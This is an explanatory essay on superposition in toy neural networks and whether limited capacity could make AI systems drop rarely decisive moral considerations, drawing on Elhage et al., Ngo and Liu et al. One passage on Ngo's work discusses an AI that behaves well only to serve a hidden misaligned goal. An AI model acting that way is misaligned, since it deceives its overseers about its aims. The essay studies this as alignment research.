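# Superposition, rare features and the loss of rarely relevant value considerations in neural networks

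## The argument that limited capacity could erase rare value considerations

Neural networks have a limited number of dimensions in which to represent what they learn. In small experimental networks, training can leave out properties of the data that have little effect on the training score. If the same thing happened to moral considerations, a system could learn the rules that settle nearly every case and lose the facts that occasionally override them. For example, the rule against taking other people's property almost always gives the right answer. But if a child will die tonight without a medicine that is in a locked pharmacy, and nobody can reach the owner, most people would say that saving the child overrides the rule. A system that had learned only the rule would not take the medicine, and tests on thousands of ordinary property cases would not have revealed the problem.

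A value consideration here is a fact about a situation that counts for or against an action, such as that the medicine belongs to someone else, that the child will die, or that a person has not consented. A value exception is a case in which a consideration that rarely decides the outcome reverses the verdict the usual rule would give. The argument does not depend on the pharmacy example, so readers who think the property rule should hold there can substitute another exception.

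### How a network can run short of room

A neural network processes its input in layers, each of which turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers called an activation vector. The length of that list is the layer's width. If the width is two, each activation vector is a point on a plane. Large language models have widths in the thousands, so their activation vectors are points in a space with thousands of dimensions, where the same geometry applies.

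A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a dog's snout in a photograph or a particular person's name in a text. Researchers usually model a feature as a direction in the space of activation vectors. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with the vectors that language systems assign to words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives the vector for "queen", as if gender and royalty each had a direction. When several features are active at once, the activation vector is the sum of their directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature.

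If a layer has at least as many dimensions as there are features, every feature can have a direction at right angles to all the others, and later layers can read each one separately. If it has fewer, the network must either drop some features or let their directions overlap. Training gives a dropped feature no usable direction, so later layers cannot recover its value. Using overlapping directions to represent more features than a layer has dimensions is called superposition. It causes interference, which is an error in reading one feature that comes from other active features.

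A small case shows the size of the error. Put three features of equal length in a plane, 120 degrees apart. To read the first, project the activation vector onto the first direction, which gives

$$x_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}x_2 - \tfrac{1}{2}x_3.$$

When only the first feature is active, at strength 1, the reading is 1. If the second feature also becomes active at strength 1, the reading falls to one half, even though the first feature hasn't changed. Features that are rarely active are rarely active at the same time, so this error seldom affects them.

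Whether a feature gets its own direction, an overlapping one or none depends on the training loss, a single number that measures the network's errors on its training data and that training pushes down step by step. In the basic toy models of Elhage and colleagues, the network squeezes a list of feature values into a shorter vector and then tries to reconstruct the list. The loss is

$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2,$$

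where $x_i$ is the true value of feature $i$, $x'_i$ the reconstructed value, and $I_i$ the feature's importance. Importance here has a narrow meaning: the weight that the loss puts on errors about the feature. The experimenters choose it. A fact on which a life depends has low importance if training penalises errors about it only lightly.

The same formula shows that dropping a rare feature adds little loss. In these models, a feature is active with probability $p$, when it takes a value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and is otherwise zero. A network that drops the feature minimizes its loss by always guessing the feature's average, $p/2$, which gives an average loss of $I(p/3 - p^2/4)$. This is about $0.104\,I$ for a feature active half the time and about $0.00033\,I$, roughly 300 times less, for one active once in a thousand inputs. The best guess for the rare feature is 0.0005, so the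 network behaves almost exactly as it would if the feature never occurred.

### The argument in steps

With these terms in place, the worry takes the form of three premises and a conclusion.

1. A network with fewer dimensions than there are features to represent drops or blurs the features that add little to the training loss.
2. Value considerations that are rarely relevant add little to the training loss.
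3. What a network does not represent cannot guide what it does.
4. So a trained system may keep the common rule and lose its exceptions.

The first premise comes from work on toy models. Elhage and colleagues report that a network with two dimensions and five features that are always active represents the two most important and leaves out the other three. They make no claim about values, and they write that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Their results also complicate the premise as worded, because even in toy models a feature's rarity is not enough to infer that it will be dropped. Dropping a rare feature adds little to the loss, as the arithmetic above shows, but keeping it also does little harm, because it rarely interferes with other features. When the experimenters made features sparser (less often active), the networks represented more of them.

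The second premise is a claim about training data and needs to be tested by measurement. How often a consideration matters in life may differ a good deal from how often it appears in text. The medicine case is a stock example in moral psychology, so it probably appears many times in a large training set, whereas less famous exceptions probably appear less often. Developers can also deliberately add rare cases to the training data or give errors on them extra weight.

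The third premise is in one sense a truism, but it does not justify the reverse inference. Information is stored if the network holds it, and accessible if the network can use it when it is relevant. A system that leaves the medicine on the shelf may have no representation of the child's danger, may represent the danger well but fail to use that information, or may use it but give it too little weight. The behaviour looks the same in all three cases, but only the first is a loss through limited capacity.

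### Presence, decisiveness and stakes

Discussions of "rare" considerations tend to conflate three quantities: how often a consideration is present, how often it is decisive, and how much is at stake when it is decisive. In a hypothetical set of 100,000 training decisions about property, someone's serious illness might come up in 2,000 and be decisive in ten, because in those ten the sick person will die unless someone takes a medicine without permission.

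Illness is present in 2 per cent of these decisions, which is probably often enough for even a modest network to give it a direction. Yet a network that represented illness accurately and never let it override ownership would still decide 99,990 cases correctly. Such a network has both features but lacks the connection between them, and the basic toy models do not test for that connection because they only have to reproduce their input. Elhage and colleagues also show that a network can compute with features in superposition in certain limited cases, but their example, the absolute value function, takes one number at a time and does not require one feature to override another. The first premise therefore applies most directly to considerations that are rarely present. Extending it to those that are often present but rarely decisive requires some reason to think that a shortage of dimensions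 also makes a network lose the way features combine.

Stakes are a separate matter. If a wrongful taking does one unit of harm and a preventable death does ten thousand, the ten mistakes do as much harm as 100,000 wrongful takings. A loss function that scores every decision alike gives those ten cases one ten-thousandth of the total weight. This gap between moral weight and training weight would make losing an exception serious, but it would not help cause the loss unless the stakes somehow entered the training signal. Otherwise, a trivial exception and a grave one are equally likely to survive if they are equally rare and equally weighted.

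### Ngo's account of value systematization

The idea that an AI might simplify its values and lose some of them also comes from outside the work on toy models. In *Value systematization*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo (2023) describes a process in which an agent learns to represent its earlier values as examples or special cases of simpler and broader ones. His clearest human example is utilitarianism, which starts from ordinary moral intuitions and ends with one value, welfare, that covers many of them. Another is the tendency of many Westerners to judge actions mainly by harm. People who have simplified their morality this way are much less likely than others to condemn harmless violations of other norms, such as consensually eating the dead. Ngo describes the process as a trade-off between simplicity and preserving the agent's existing values and goals, which he calls conservatism.

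Systematization in this sense need not delete anything. Ngo compares it to the way general relativity turned Newtonian mechanics into a special case, which still gives the right answers where it applies. Deletion happens through a companion process he calls value concretization, in which values become narrower. Suppose an agent brings all but one of its values under a single overarching value. The value left over then makes up a disproportionate share of the remaining complexity, so discarding it would simplify the whole considerably.

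Ngo also applies concretization to a hidden bad goal. An AI that behaves well only to serve a misaligned aim earns no more reward than one that simply has good values, and if the aim rarely affects its actions, training may favour the simpler arrangement without it. He suggests that a network might do this by pruning unused circuits, and asks for pointers to relevant work. Ngo sees this as a hopeful possibility, but the mechanism is not specific to bad goals. Although he does not make this inference himself, his account suggests that a concern for the dying child would face the same pressure if it rarely changed what the system did, at least if training cases seldom rewarded acting on it.

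Ngo argues that human brains are much more constrained in size and data than artificial networks, and he expects advanced AI systems to need simplicity less than people do. This counts against the capacity argument, and his account of systematization doesn't depend on a shortage of dimensions. The first premise and Ngo's account are therefore separate claims made by different people, and neither *Value systematization* nor the toy-model work makes the whole argument.

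### The missing force

One commenter under Ngo's post objects that no one has shown that anything drives the process. People systematize their values through explicit reasoning when they do moral philosophy, which tells us little about what a training algorithm does to a network. It is also unclear why an agent would do this to itself. If it cares about X, Y and Z for their own sake, and discovers a simpler value W that roughly generates all three, it has no reason to start caring about W instead. It might use W as a shortcut for quick decisions, but it would check the results against X, Y and Z. For W to replace them, the agent would need a drive towards simplicity strong enough to override the values it already has.

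Ngo replies that the earlier values are often too poorly defined to be left as they are. Someone who holds two moral rules has no procedure for cases where they conflict, and a simpler value provides one. He thinks it reasonable to assume that highly capable minds will have ways of noticing and correcting the parts of their thinking that do not make sense.

This answers half of the objection, because it gives a reflective agent a motive but does not identify a force in training. The post suggests candidates, chiefly the known bias of network training towards simple solutions and the techniques developers use to strengthen it, such as weight decay (a penalty on large weights). It is an open question whether these act on values in particular, and Ngo calls the idea very speculative. A shortage of width would be a more definite force, since it would operate even without a bias towards simplicity.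 This is the main point that the work on superposition could add to his account, if its results carry over.

The same commenter argues that if an agent's other values always outweigh one of its concerns, the agent can delete that concern without changing its behaviour. If the concern sometimes outweighs the others, deleting it would change behaviour, so it is more efficient to keep a trimmed version that becomes active only in those cases. A value exception can fairly be described as this kind of trimmed concern. On this view, a rational agent simplifying its values would keep the medicine case and discard only concerns that never affected its behaviour.

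### Losing a consideration and demoting it

Losing a value consideration to limited capacity would differ from demoting it after reflection. Ngo gives the example of a person who values honesty for its own sake, becomes a utilitarian, decides that honesty matters only for its results, and starts lying whenever that is useful. This person gives honesty a different standing but still knows what a lie is and could explain why others object to it. A network that had dropped the corresponding feature could not recognize a lie, explain the objection to it, or decide that honesty matters less.

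The remedies differ as well. Extra width might restore a dropped feature but would not persuade a utilitarian not to lie. The errors can also run in different directions. An agent that simplified its values to welfare would handle the pharmacy case well, taking the medicine at once, but it might set aside the property rule far too readily. Ngo describes a case that blurs this distinction, in which a model reasons about how to trade off its goals and training then distils the conclusions into its weights. Even there, the simplification begins with a judgement about values and not with a lack of capacity.

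The strength of the argument depends on whether larger models recover the features that smaller ones drop, and on whether value considerations resemble the features in toy models. If larger models do recover them, capacity loss would mainly be a problem for small models, or for considerations so rare that even the largest models miss them. If some features stay lost as models grow, the problem would also affect the systems people trust with the most consequential decisions. As for the resemblance, a feature in a toy model is independent of the others and has its own term in the loss, so the network can drop it without losing anything else. The exception for the dying child involves death, need and ownership, which a language model has to represent for many other purposes, and it is far from clear that training could discard it in the same way.

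## Which features toy models keep, share or drop

The toy models behind the first premise are small enough to work through by hand, and doing so shows which properties of a feature put it at risk of being lost. Rarity matters less, and less directly, than the argument in the previous section assumes.

### How the basic model works

Each input to the basic model is a list of $n$ numbers, one for each feature. Elhage and colleagues generate these lists by drawing each feature independently from the distribution in the previous section. A feature's frequency is the probability $p$ that it is active. Because the experimenters made the features themselves, they know exactly what the network should recover, which nobody knows for a language model.

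The network multiplies the input $x$ by a matrix $W$ with $m$ rows and $n$ columns, where $m$ is smaller than $n$:

$$h = Wx.$$

Column $i$ of $W$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $h$ is the activation vector. To read the features back, the network projects $h$ onto each of the same directions, adds a constant called a bias to each result, and replaces negative numbers with zero. This last step is called a ReLU. The output is

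$$x' = \text{ReLU}(W^T W x + b).$$

Training adjusts $W$ and $b$ to reduce the importance-weighted squared error given in the previous section. The network represents a feature if the corresponding column of $W$ has length about 1, and has dropped it if the length is about 0. The off-diagonal entries of $W^T W$ give the overlaps between directions.

The forum post *Thoughts on Toy Models of Superposition* describes two uses for the bias. It lets the network output the average value of a feature it has dropped. A slightly negative bias also pushes small amounts of interference below zero, where the ReLU removes them, although it also lowers the outputs for features that are present.

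The ReLU makes superposition worthwhile. Without it, Elhage and colleagues note, the network never benefits from representing more features than it has dimensions. In the earlier example of three directions 120 degrees apart, one active feature gives the other two a reading of minus one half. The ReLU sets both to zero, so the network recovers the input exactly whenever only one feature is active. But Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that this has a limit. If all three features are active at equal strength, their directions cancel and $h$ is zero. An empty input also gives zero, so no later computation could tell the two inputs apart.

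### Twenty features in five dimensions

In their first experiment, Elhage and colleagues trained networks to pass 20 features through five dimensions. They set the importance of feature $i$ to $0.7^i$, so errors on the first feature counted nearly 900 times as much as errors on the last. A network without a ReLU kept the five most important features at every sparsity level. A network with a ReLU did the same when the features were always active. As they made all the features rarer, the ReLU network represented more of them by letting their directions overlap. The overlap began among the less important features and gradually spread to the most important ones. A larger version with 80 features and 20 dimensions gave similar results.

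Elhage and colleagues trained toy networks to represent five features in two dimensions. When all five features are always active, the network keeps only two. When each feature is zero 80 per cent of the time, it keeps the four most important as two antipodal pairs (pairs of features that point in exactly opposite directions) and drops the fifth. At 90 per cent, it keeps all five and arranges them as a pentagon.

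In these runs every feature has the same frequency, so only importance determines which ones the network drops first. The runs show that a network can hold more features when all of them are rare, but they don't test what happens to one rare feature among common ones.

The network can therefore drop a feature, make it share dimensions with others, or give it a dimension of its own. To see how sharp the boundaries between these outcomes are, Elhage and colleagues trained networks with two features and one dimension. They fixed the importance of one feature at 1, varied the other's from 0.1 to 10, and varied the frequency of both together. They trained ten networks for each combination, discarded the worst and averaged the rest. The resulting map, which they call a phase diagram by analogy with physics, has a region for each outcome. At a boundary, a small change in importance or frequency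 can take a feature from full representation to none, because the calculated losses of the competing arrangements cross there and the arrangement with the lowest loss changes abruptly.

Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI reproduced parts of this work, and Elhage and colleagues published the researchers' comments alongside it. Redwood's researchers found that the phase diagrams look quite different when another activation function replaces the ReLU. Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the two-feature case exactly, without the bias, and found that some of the transitions are gradual. He also found that in one region where both features are important and frequently active, the network gives them nearly the same direction and so confuses them. He added that near a transition, the best arrangement can be much harder to reach through training than an inferior one. A network may therefore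 drop a feature even though keeping it would give a lower loss.

A network can drop some features even when all are equally important. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) describes a partial phase in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions but still drops some. Elhage and colleagues also found that some features ended up with no direction in a run with 400 identical features and 30 dimensions. Since the features were identical, the random starting point of training presumably determined which ones were dropped.

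### Two features in one dimension

The effect of rarity is clearest in the smallest case, a network with one dimension and two features. The main feature has importance 1 and frequency $p_1$, and the extra feature has importance $I$ and frequency $p_2$. The two frequencies can differ, unlike in the phase diagram.

If the network gives the whole dimension to the main feature, it recovers that feature perfectly and always outputs the average for the extra one. As the previous section showed, this costs

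$$I\left(\frac{p_2}{3} - \frac{p_2^2}{4}\right).$$

Alternatively, the network can store the two features in opposite directions, so that $h = x_1 - x_2$. Its outputs are $\text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ and $\text{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$. If only one feature is active, both outputs are exactly right. If both are active, each output is too low by the smaller of the two values. For instance, with values of 0.7 and 0.2, $h$ is 0.5 and the outputs are 0.5 and 0, so each is 0.2 too low.

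Both features are active with probability $p_1p_2$. The square of the smaller of two random numbers between 0 and 1 averages $\int_0^1 2t^2(1-t)\,dt = 1/6$, so sharing costs

$$\frac{(1+I)\,p_1p_2}{6}.$$

Setting this below the cost of dropping the extra feature and dividing both sides by $p_2$ shows that sharing wins when

$$p_1 < \frac{2I}{1+I}\left(1 - \frac{3p_2}{4}\right).$$

When $p_2$ is very small, the bracket is nearly 1 and the condition becomes $p_1 < 2I/(1+I)$. If the extra feature has a tenth of the main feature's importance, sharing is better as long as the main feature is active in less than about 18 per cent of inputs. If it has a hundredth of the importance, the limit is about 2 per cent. The network could also drop the main feature instead, but the loss from doing so doesn't fall as the extra feature becomes rarer, so this option can soon be ruled out.

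In this case the extra feature's rarity cancels out. A feature active once in a million inputs adds a thousand times less to the loss than one active once in a thousand, but sharing with it also causes a thousand times fewer errors. The network drops the extra feature when that feature has low importance and the main feature is often active. If the main feature is nearly always active, the two collide almost every time the extra feature appears, and the collisions also make the network read the more important feature less accurately.

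These formulas compare two fixed arrangements, but training can adjust the weights freely. Adjusting them can only reduce the loss from sharing, so whenever the condition holds, dropping the feature is not the best solution. However, the difference in loss between the two arrangements shrinks as $p_2$ does, so training gets a weaker signal when the feature is very rare. The calculation doesn't show how long training would take to find the better arrangement.

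The exact limit depends on the values that features take. Shi and colleagues consider a case where two equally important features are each either on or off, and on with probability $p$. Dropping one adds $p$ to the expected loss if the network always outputs zero for it, while having both share a dimension adds $2p^2$, so sharing gives the lower loss when $p$ is below one half. If the network can output the dropped feature's average instead, dropping adds only $p(1-p)$ and the limit falls to one third. They also show that the best linear readout (one without a ReLU) from the shared dimension explains only half the variance of each feature, however rare the features are. A researcher using a linear test could therefore conclude that a feature was poorly represented even though the network could recover it almost perfectly.

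### When rarity does count against a feature

Opposite directions work well because the main feature, when active alone, pushes the extra feature's reading below zero, where the ReLU removes it. If the two directions point partly the same way, the main feature raises the reading instead. With an overlap of $c$ and no bias, a main feature of strength $x_1$ produces a false reading of $c\,x_1$ when the extra feature is absent. These false readings add about $I p_1 c^2/3$ to the loss, however rare the extra feature is. Representing the extra feature reduces the loss by at most about $I p_2/3$, which shrinks with the feature's frequency. The false readings therefore outweigh the benefit once $p_2$ is below $c^2p_1$. With an overlap of 0.3 and a main feature active in a tenth of inputs, this happens when the extra feature is active in fewer than about nine inputs in a thousand.

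A bias of $-c$ prevents the partner alone from producing a false reading. The network then misses weak activations of the extra feature and underestimates strong ones, but these errors occur only when that feature is active, so they also shrink as it becomes rarer. In this simple case, a suitable bias can make rarity largely cancel out again. The bias helps less when making room for a rare feature pushes common features closer together.

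Elhage and colleagues began with five equally important features in two dimensions, each active in 5 per cent of inputs. The network arranged them as a regular pentagon. Then they changed how often one feature was active. The other four moved away from it when it was active more often and towards it when it was active less often. Once it was rare enough, its vector shrank to zero and the other four formed two antipodal pairs.

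A rough count shows why a regular pentagon is slightly better than two antipodal pairs for representing five features in two dimensions. The count covers only inputs with one active feature, ignores the biases, and uses the loss from dropping one ordinary feature as its unit. Neighbouring directions in the pentagon are 72 degrees apart and overlap by 0.31, so each active feature causes a false reading in each of its two neighbours. Each of these ten false readings adds about 0.095 to the loss, for a total of about 0.95. Two antipodal pairs avoid these false readings but leave out one feature, which adds 1.

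If the fifth feature becomes ten times rarer, dropping it adds only 0.1 to the loss. But the other four features cause eight of the ten false readings in the pentagon, and these still add 0.76. Six of the eight are false readings of those four features themselves, because the pentagon forces them closer together. Keeping the rare feature would therefore make the network represent its common features less accurately. The trained networks bend the pentagon and use small negative biases, so they can keep rarer features than this count suggests, but the same imbalance grows as the feature becomes rarer.

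The two cases have different results because whether a rare feature survives depends on what it displaces. A rare feature that fits into an existing arrangement can survive at almost any frequency, but one that requires common features to move has to be frequent enough to make up for disrupting them.

### Capacity as a budget

These examples are special cases of a more general account. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, treat the dimensions of a layer as a budget that training divides among the features. They define the capacity of feature $i$, with direction $w_i$, as

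$$C_i = \frac{(w_i \cdot w_i)^2}{\sum_j (w_i \cdot w_j)^2}.$$

The sum runs over all features, including feature $i$. A feature has capacity 1 if its direction is at right angles to all the others, one half if it belongs to an isolated antipodal pair, and 0 if the network has dropped it. The capacities cannot add up to more than the number of dimensions. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) reports that trained toy models come close to this limit, so one feature's capacity can usually increase only if the capacity of others decreases.

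A feature's marginal benefit is how much the loss would fall if the feature received slightly more capacity. If two features share dimensions and one has a larger marginal benefit, moving capacity to that feature lowers the loss. At the best allocation, all partly represented features therefore have the same marginal benefit. A feature keeps a full dimension if its marginal benefit is above this shared level even with that dimension, and gets no capacity if its marginal benefit is below the level even with none. A network can thus drop a useful feature because the same capacity reduces the loss more elsewhere.

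Sharing capacity among many features works best when each addition to a feature's capacity helps less than the previous one. If each addition helps more, the best allocation gives each feature either full capacity or none. Scherlis and colleagues show this in a model that must compute a weighted sum of squared features, $y = \sum_i v_i x_i^2$, where $v_i$ acts as the importance of feature $i$. In this model, the outcome depends on the features' kurtosis, a measure of how much of their variation comes from rare, extreme values. Kurtosis is 3 for a normal distribution (a bell curve) and higher for features that are usually zero.

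If the kurtosis $k$ is 3 or less, the network gives the most important features a dimension each and drops the rest. If $k$ is above 3, the network gives a feature its own dimension when $v_i$ exceeds a level $\lambda$, which depends on the competition for capacity, and drops it when $v_i$ is below $2\lambda/(k-1)$. Features in between share dimensions. For features whose active values are spread evenly around zero, $k = 9/(5p)$, so as all features become rarer, $k$ rises and the range of $v_i$ in which they share widens.

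Their formulas show the size of this effect in an example with six features in three dimensions, five of them equally important. If each feature is active half the time, the network drops the sixth when it is less than about 85 per cent as important as each of the others. That threshold falls to 18 per cent if each feature is active a tenth of the time, and to about 2 per cent if each is active in one input in a hundred.

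These figures describe what happens when every feature becomes rarer together, so they don't give a rule for a single rare feature. Scherlis and colleagues assume that all features have the same distribution and the same variance. To keep that variance, a feature that becomes rarer must take larger values when active, whereas in the basic model active values stay between 0 and 1.

The details also vary between models. The basic model of Elhage and colleagues often settles on antipodal pairs, so many features have a capacity of about one half. In the quadratic model, capacity changes smoothly. With six features in three dimensions, Scherlis and colleagues found that a feature in the basic model can share dimensions even when it is orders of magnitude more important than the rest. This does not happen in their own model. The general pattern has some mathematical support. In *Effects of sparsity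 and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026) prove upper and lower bounds on the reconstruction loss for a family of similar models and confirm some of the original findings. The bounds are tight when features are very sparse.

### Common features among rare ones

Real training data contains both common and rare features. Jain (2024), in *Effects of Non-Uniform Sparsity on Superposition in Toy Models*, gave five features different frequencies and trained networks with two dimensions from eight random starting points for each of four set-ups. None of the networks represented all five features, and many represented only three.

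When the most important features were also the most frequent, the networks represented the fewest features and tended to give the important ones their own dimensions. This set-up most closely matches the worry about values, in which the usual considerations are common and heavily weighted, while the exceptional ones are rare and given little weight. The two-feature formula gives the same result, since sharing a dimension is worst when the other feature is both important and frequent. When the most important features were instead the rarest, every feature the network kept was in superposition.

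When all five features were equally important, the networks dropped the most frequent ones, which surprised Jain. A reader of the post suggested that frequent features are the hardest to represent. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical work on deep learning, gives a similar explanation, that a frequent feature collides with others on many inputs, so the same overlap leads to a higher loss. Another reader suggested that the network could use the bias to handle a feature that is almost always active.

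The formula for the loss from dropping a feature supports both suggestions. With importance 1, this loss is $p/3 - p^2/4$, which rises until $p$ is two thirds and then falls. Dropping a feature that is always active gives a loss of $1/12$, the same as dropping one that is active a third of the time, because a constant guess approximates the always-active feature fairly well. But the always-active feature interferes with others three times as often, so the network does better to drop it and use the space for rarer ones, which is the opposite of what the argument about values implies.

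The evidence does not show that a network always loses some features when their frequencies are unequal, a possibility Jain raises. In the pentagon experiment, the network kept all five features when one was only somewhat rarer than the others. Networks with two dimensions are also hard to train. Elhage and colleagues had to fit each one several times and select the best, so poor training may explain some of the missing features in Jain's runs. The pattern across the set-ups is more informative than the number of features lost.

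Networks can also merge features that occur together. Elhage and colleagues trained networks on pairs of features that were always active at the same time, although their values varied independently. The networks tended to represent the two at right angles when there was enough room, but otherwise kept only their sum and lost the difference. The sum indicates that something in the pair is present, but not how much of each. If taking an object and lacking permission to take it nearly always occurred together, for example, a network short of room might keep a single combined feature and lose the distinction on which an exception depends. In these experiments, though, the merging became stronger as features became more frequent, and the networks kept the two features separate when the pairs were rare.

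### Features that matter only sometimes

So far, each feature has had a fixed importance. Value considerations are often present without affecting the verdict, so their importance seems to depend on the context. The forum post *Conditional Importance in Toy Models of Superposition* reports an experiment on this, using the imagined example of texts that are either comedies or tragedies. A network must pass 20 independent features through ten dimensions, but errors about the first ten features count only in comedies and errors about the other ten only in tragedies. The features are equally common in both.

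Features that never mattered at the same time did not share dimensions easily. The networks represented about 16 to 18 features, roughly as many as networks trained with a fixed importance for each feature, and features from the same group interfered as readily as features from different groups. This is because an unimportant feature still causes interference when it is active. If a feature for repetition shares a direction with one for exclamation marks, the exclamation marks in a comedy disturb the reading of repetition whether or not they matter.

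A reader of the post pointed out that the task is equivalent to one with fixed importance. If the context is independent of the features and the network cannot observe it, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[I_{\text{context}}\,(x-x')^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[I_{\text{context}}\big]\;\mathbb{E}\big[(x-x')^2\big].$$

Only a feature's average importance matters, which gives one way to connect the toy models to considerations that are often present but seldom decisive. In the earlier set of 100,000 decisions about property, illness was present in 2,000 and decisive in ten. If errors about illness counted only in those ten, and the network couldn't tell which they were, the average importance of illness would be 10/2,000, or 0.005. By the two-feature formula, the network would then drop illness in favour of a partner of importance 1 that was active in more than about 1 per cent of inputs. Being seldom decisive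 therefore puts a feature at greater risk of being dropped than being seldom present, because it lowers the feature's importance, which does not cancel out.

In a second version of the experiment, *Conditional Importance in Toy Models of Superposition* built the context into the input by setting each feature to zero whenever it did not matter. The networks then represented all 20 features, with no interference within either group. In effect, the feature for repetition had become a feature for repetition in a comedy. The post suggests that larger models may form such combined features where they can work out the context, but leaves testing this to future work.

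For the illness example, a combined feature might be "an illness that will be fatal without this medicine". It would be active in only ten of the 100,000 decisions, but it would matter every time. With an importance of 1, it would be worth keeping alongside a partner of almost any frequency under the two-feature formula. Using the combined feature replaces low importance with low frequency, which is much less likely to make the toy model drop a feature. A network could only benefit from this if it had already learned to recognize the combination, which requires a computation that the basic toy model doesn't perform.

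### What the experimenters supply

In most of these experiments the features are independent, so the network can't infer a missing feature from the ones it keeps. In ordinary data, related features might let it recover part of what it dropped. But the correlated pairs show that correlation can also cause features to merge, so it could make losses either smaller or larger.

The hand-set importances in toy models have no direct counterpart in a language model. A feature matters to a language model's training only through its effect on the model's predictions, and that effect depends on how the rest of the network can use the feature. A feature might help predictions little early in training and much more once later layers have learned to use it.

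The task is the least realistic part of the basic model. The network only has to reproduce its input, so preserving any feature improves its performance, even if no decision depends on that feature. The model of Scherlis and colleagues instead computes a function of the features, but it also ignores some features, makes others share dimensions and gives others a dimension of their own. The absolute-value networks of Elhage and colleagues, which handled 100 features with 40 neurons, also used superposition once the features were sparse enough. Superposition therefore also occurs in networks that do more than copy their input, although neither task requires one feature to override another.

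## What theory says about adding width

The networks in the previous section had a fixed width, so they don't show whether a larger model would recover the features that a smaller one drops. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) studied the effect of width in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* to explain neural scaling laws, the regular way a language model's loss falls as the model gets larger. Their toy model has thousands of features, ranging from common to very rare, so it also predicts what happens to the rare ones as width grows.

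### A toy model with common and rare features

Liu and colleagues kept the design of the basic toy model and changed its data. Feature $i$ is active with probability $p_i$, and an active feature takes a random value between 0 and 2. Errors about all features have the same importance, so a feature's weight in the loss depends only on how often it is active. In most runs, the frequency falls as a power of the feature's rank:

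$$p_i \propto \frac{1}{i^{\alpha}}.$$

If $\alpha$ is 1, the feature at rank 1,000 is a thousand times rarer than the most common one. Word frequencies roughly follow this pattern, which linguists call Zipf's law. A larger $\alpha$ makes the frequencies fall more steeply. Liu and colleagues scaled the frequencies so that, on average, one feature was active per input. They trained small networks with 1,000 features and 10 to 100 dimensions, and large ones with 10,240 features and 8 to 1,024 dimensions. Each training step used new data, so the networks were not limited by the shortage of examples found in a real training set.

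The experiments controlled the amount of superposition with weight decay, which normally shrinks every feature's vector slightly at each step. Under this ordinary weight decay, the number of represented features stayed close to the width ("weak superposition"). When a reversed term pulled every vector towards length 1 instead, the networks gave every feature a direction, however rare the feature was ("strong superposition").

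The experimenters therefore imposed both regimes. Weight decay probably upsets the balance that made rarity cancel out in the two-feature calculation, because it shrinks all vectors at the same rate while the loss does less to maintain a rare feature's vector. Reversed weight decay has the opposite bias, since it lengthens a rare feature's vector even if the loss hardly rewards doing so. The runs show the effects of each regime, but not which one ordinary training would produce.

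### Weak superposition: late and sudden recovery

Suppose a network represents the $r$ most frequent features perfectly and outputs zero for the rest. Its loss is

$$L = \frac{4}{3}\sum_{i>r} p_i,$$

where 4/3 is the average square of an active feature's value. The loss is thus proportional to the summed frequency of the features that the network has not learned. Losses in the trained networks came close to this prediction, and were slightly higher because the networks did not learn exactly the top $r$ features.

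In the purest case, $r$ equals the width $m$, so each extra dimension recovers the most frequent feature still missing. A rare feature gains nothing from added width until the width reaches its frequency rank, and then the network represents it fully. For example, the feature at rank one million would need a width of one million, and a network half that wide would represent it no better than a network of width 1,000.

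The network drops features below a threshold frequency, which falls with width $m$ as $m^{-\alpha}$. With $\alpha = 1$, doubling the width halves the threshold. The training experiments in the next section measure this threshold directly. The overall loss falls more slowly, roughly as $m^{-(\alpha-1)}$ for $\alpha$ above 1, so at $\alpha = 1.2$ doubling the width lowers it by only 13 per cent.

### Strong superposition: a gradual fall in noise

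When every feature has a direction, the remaining error comes from interference, which adds to the loss in proportion to the squared overlaps between directions. Geometry sets a limit on how small the overlaps can be. Among $n$ vectors of length 1 in $m$ dimensions, at least one pair must overlap by

$$\sqrt{\frac{n-m}{m(n-1)}}$$

or more. When $n$ is much larger than $m$, this is about $1/\sqrt{m}$. Squared overlaps, and with them the loss, should therefore fall roughly as $1/m$.

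The results for the large networks agreed with this prediction. Liu and colleagues fitted the loss to $1/m^{\alpha_m}$ and found an exponent $\alpha_m$ of 1.01 when feature frequencies fell exponentially with rank, 1.0 when they followed a power law, and 0.89 when they fell linearly. The loss was also roughly proportional to the average number of active features, as expected if the errors come from interference, but varying that number did not change the exponent.

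In this regime, adding width steadily reduces the noise in a rare feature's reading, even before the width reaches the feature's rank. Quadrupling the width halves the interference from any one other feature, with the typical overlap falling from about 0.032 at width 1,000 to 0.016 at width 4,000.

This applies fully only to the more frequent features. In the trained networks, their vectors were slightly longer than 1, while those of rarer features were slightly shorter than 1, with few in between. Liu and colleagues call the features with longer vectors strongly represented. Their vectors were nearly perpendicular to each other, with squared overlaps close to the geometric minimum. But only a limited number of vectors can be this well separated. At most $m(m+1)/2$ vectors can have equal overlaps between all pairs, and the trained networks had about $m^2/2$ strongly represented features.

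The other features, called weakly represented, had larger overlaps. Their mean squared overlap was above $1/m$ in every run, and in some runs it was close to 1 and hardly fell as width increased. Two features with an overlap near 1 point in almost the same direction, so a network might detect that one of a group of rare features was present but be unable to tell which.

For example, suppose there are ten million features. A network of width 1,000 has room for about 500,000 strongly represented features, or 5 per cent. At width 2,000 there is room for two million, or 20 per cent, and at width 4,472 there is room for almost all of them. Under weak superposition, the same three networks would represent only 1,000, 2,000 and 4,472 features.

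If feature frequencies follow Zipf's law and one feature is active per input on average, then under strong superposition the network of width 1,000 strongly represents features active in more than about one input in 8 million. Under weak superposition, it would drop all features active in fewer than one input in 17,000. The rarest features also have a kind of threshold under strong superposition, but they reach it at a much smaller width than under weak superposition. The width a feature needs grows with the square root of its rank, so the feature at rank three million becomes strongly represented at a width of about 2,450.

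The example extrapolates far beyond the networks that Liu and colleagues trained, the largest of which had 10,240 features. They consider the division into two groups too simple and think that the space a feature occupies may shrink continuously as it becomes rarer, so the change at the threshold is probably smoother than the example suggests.

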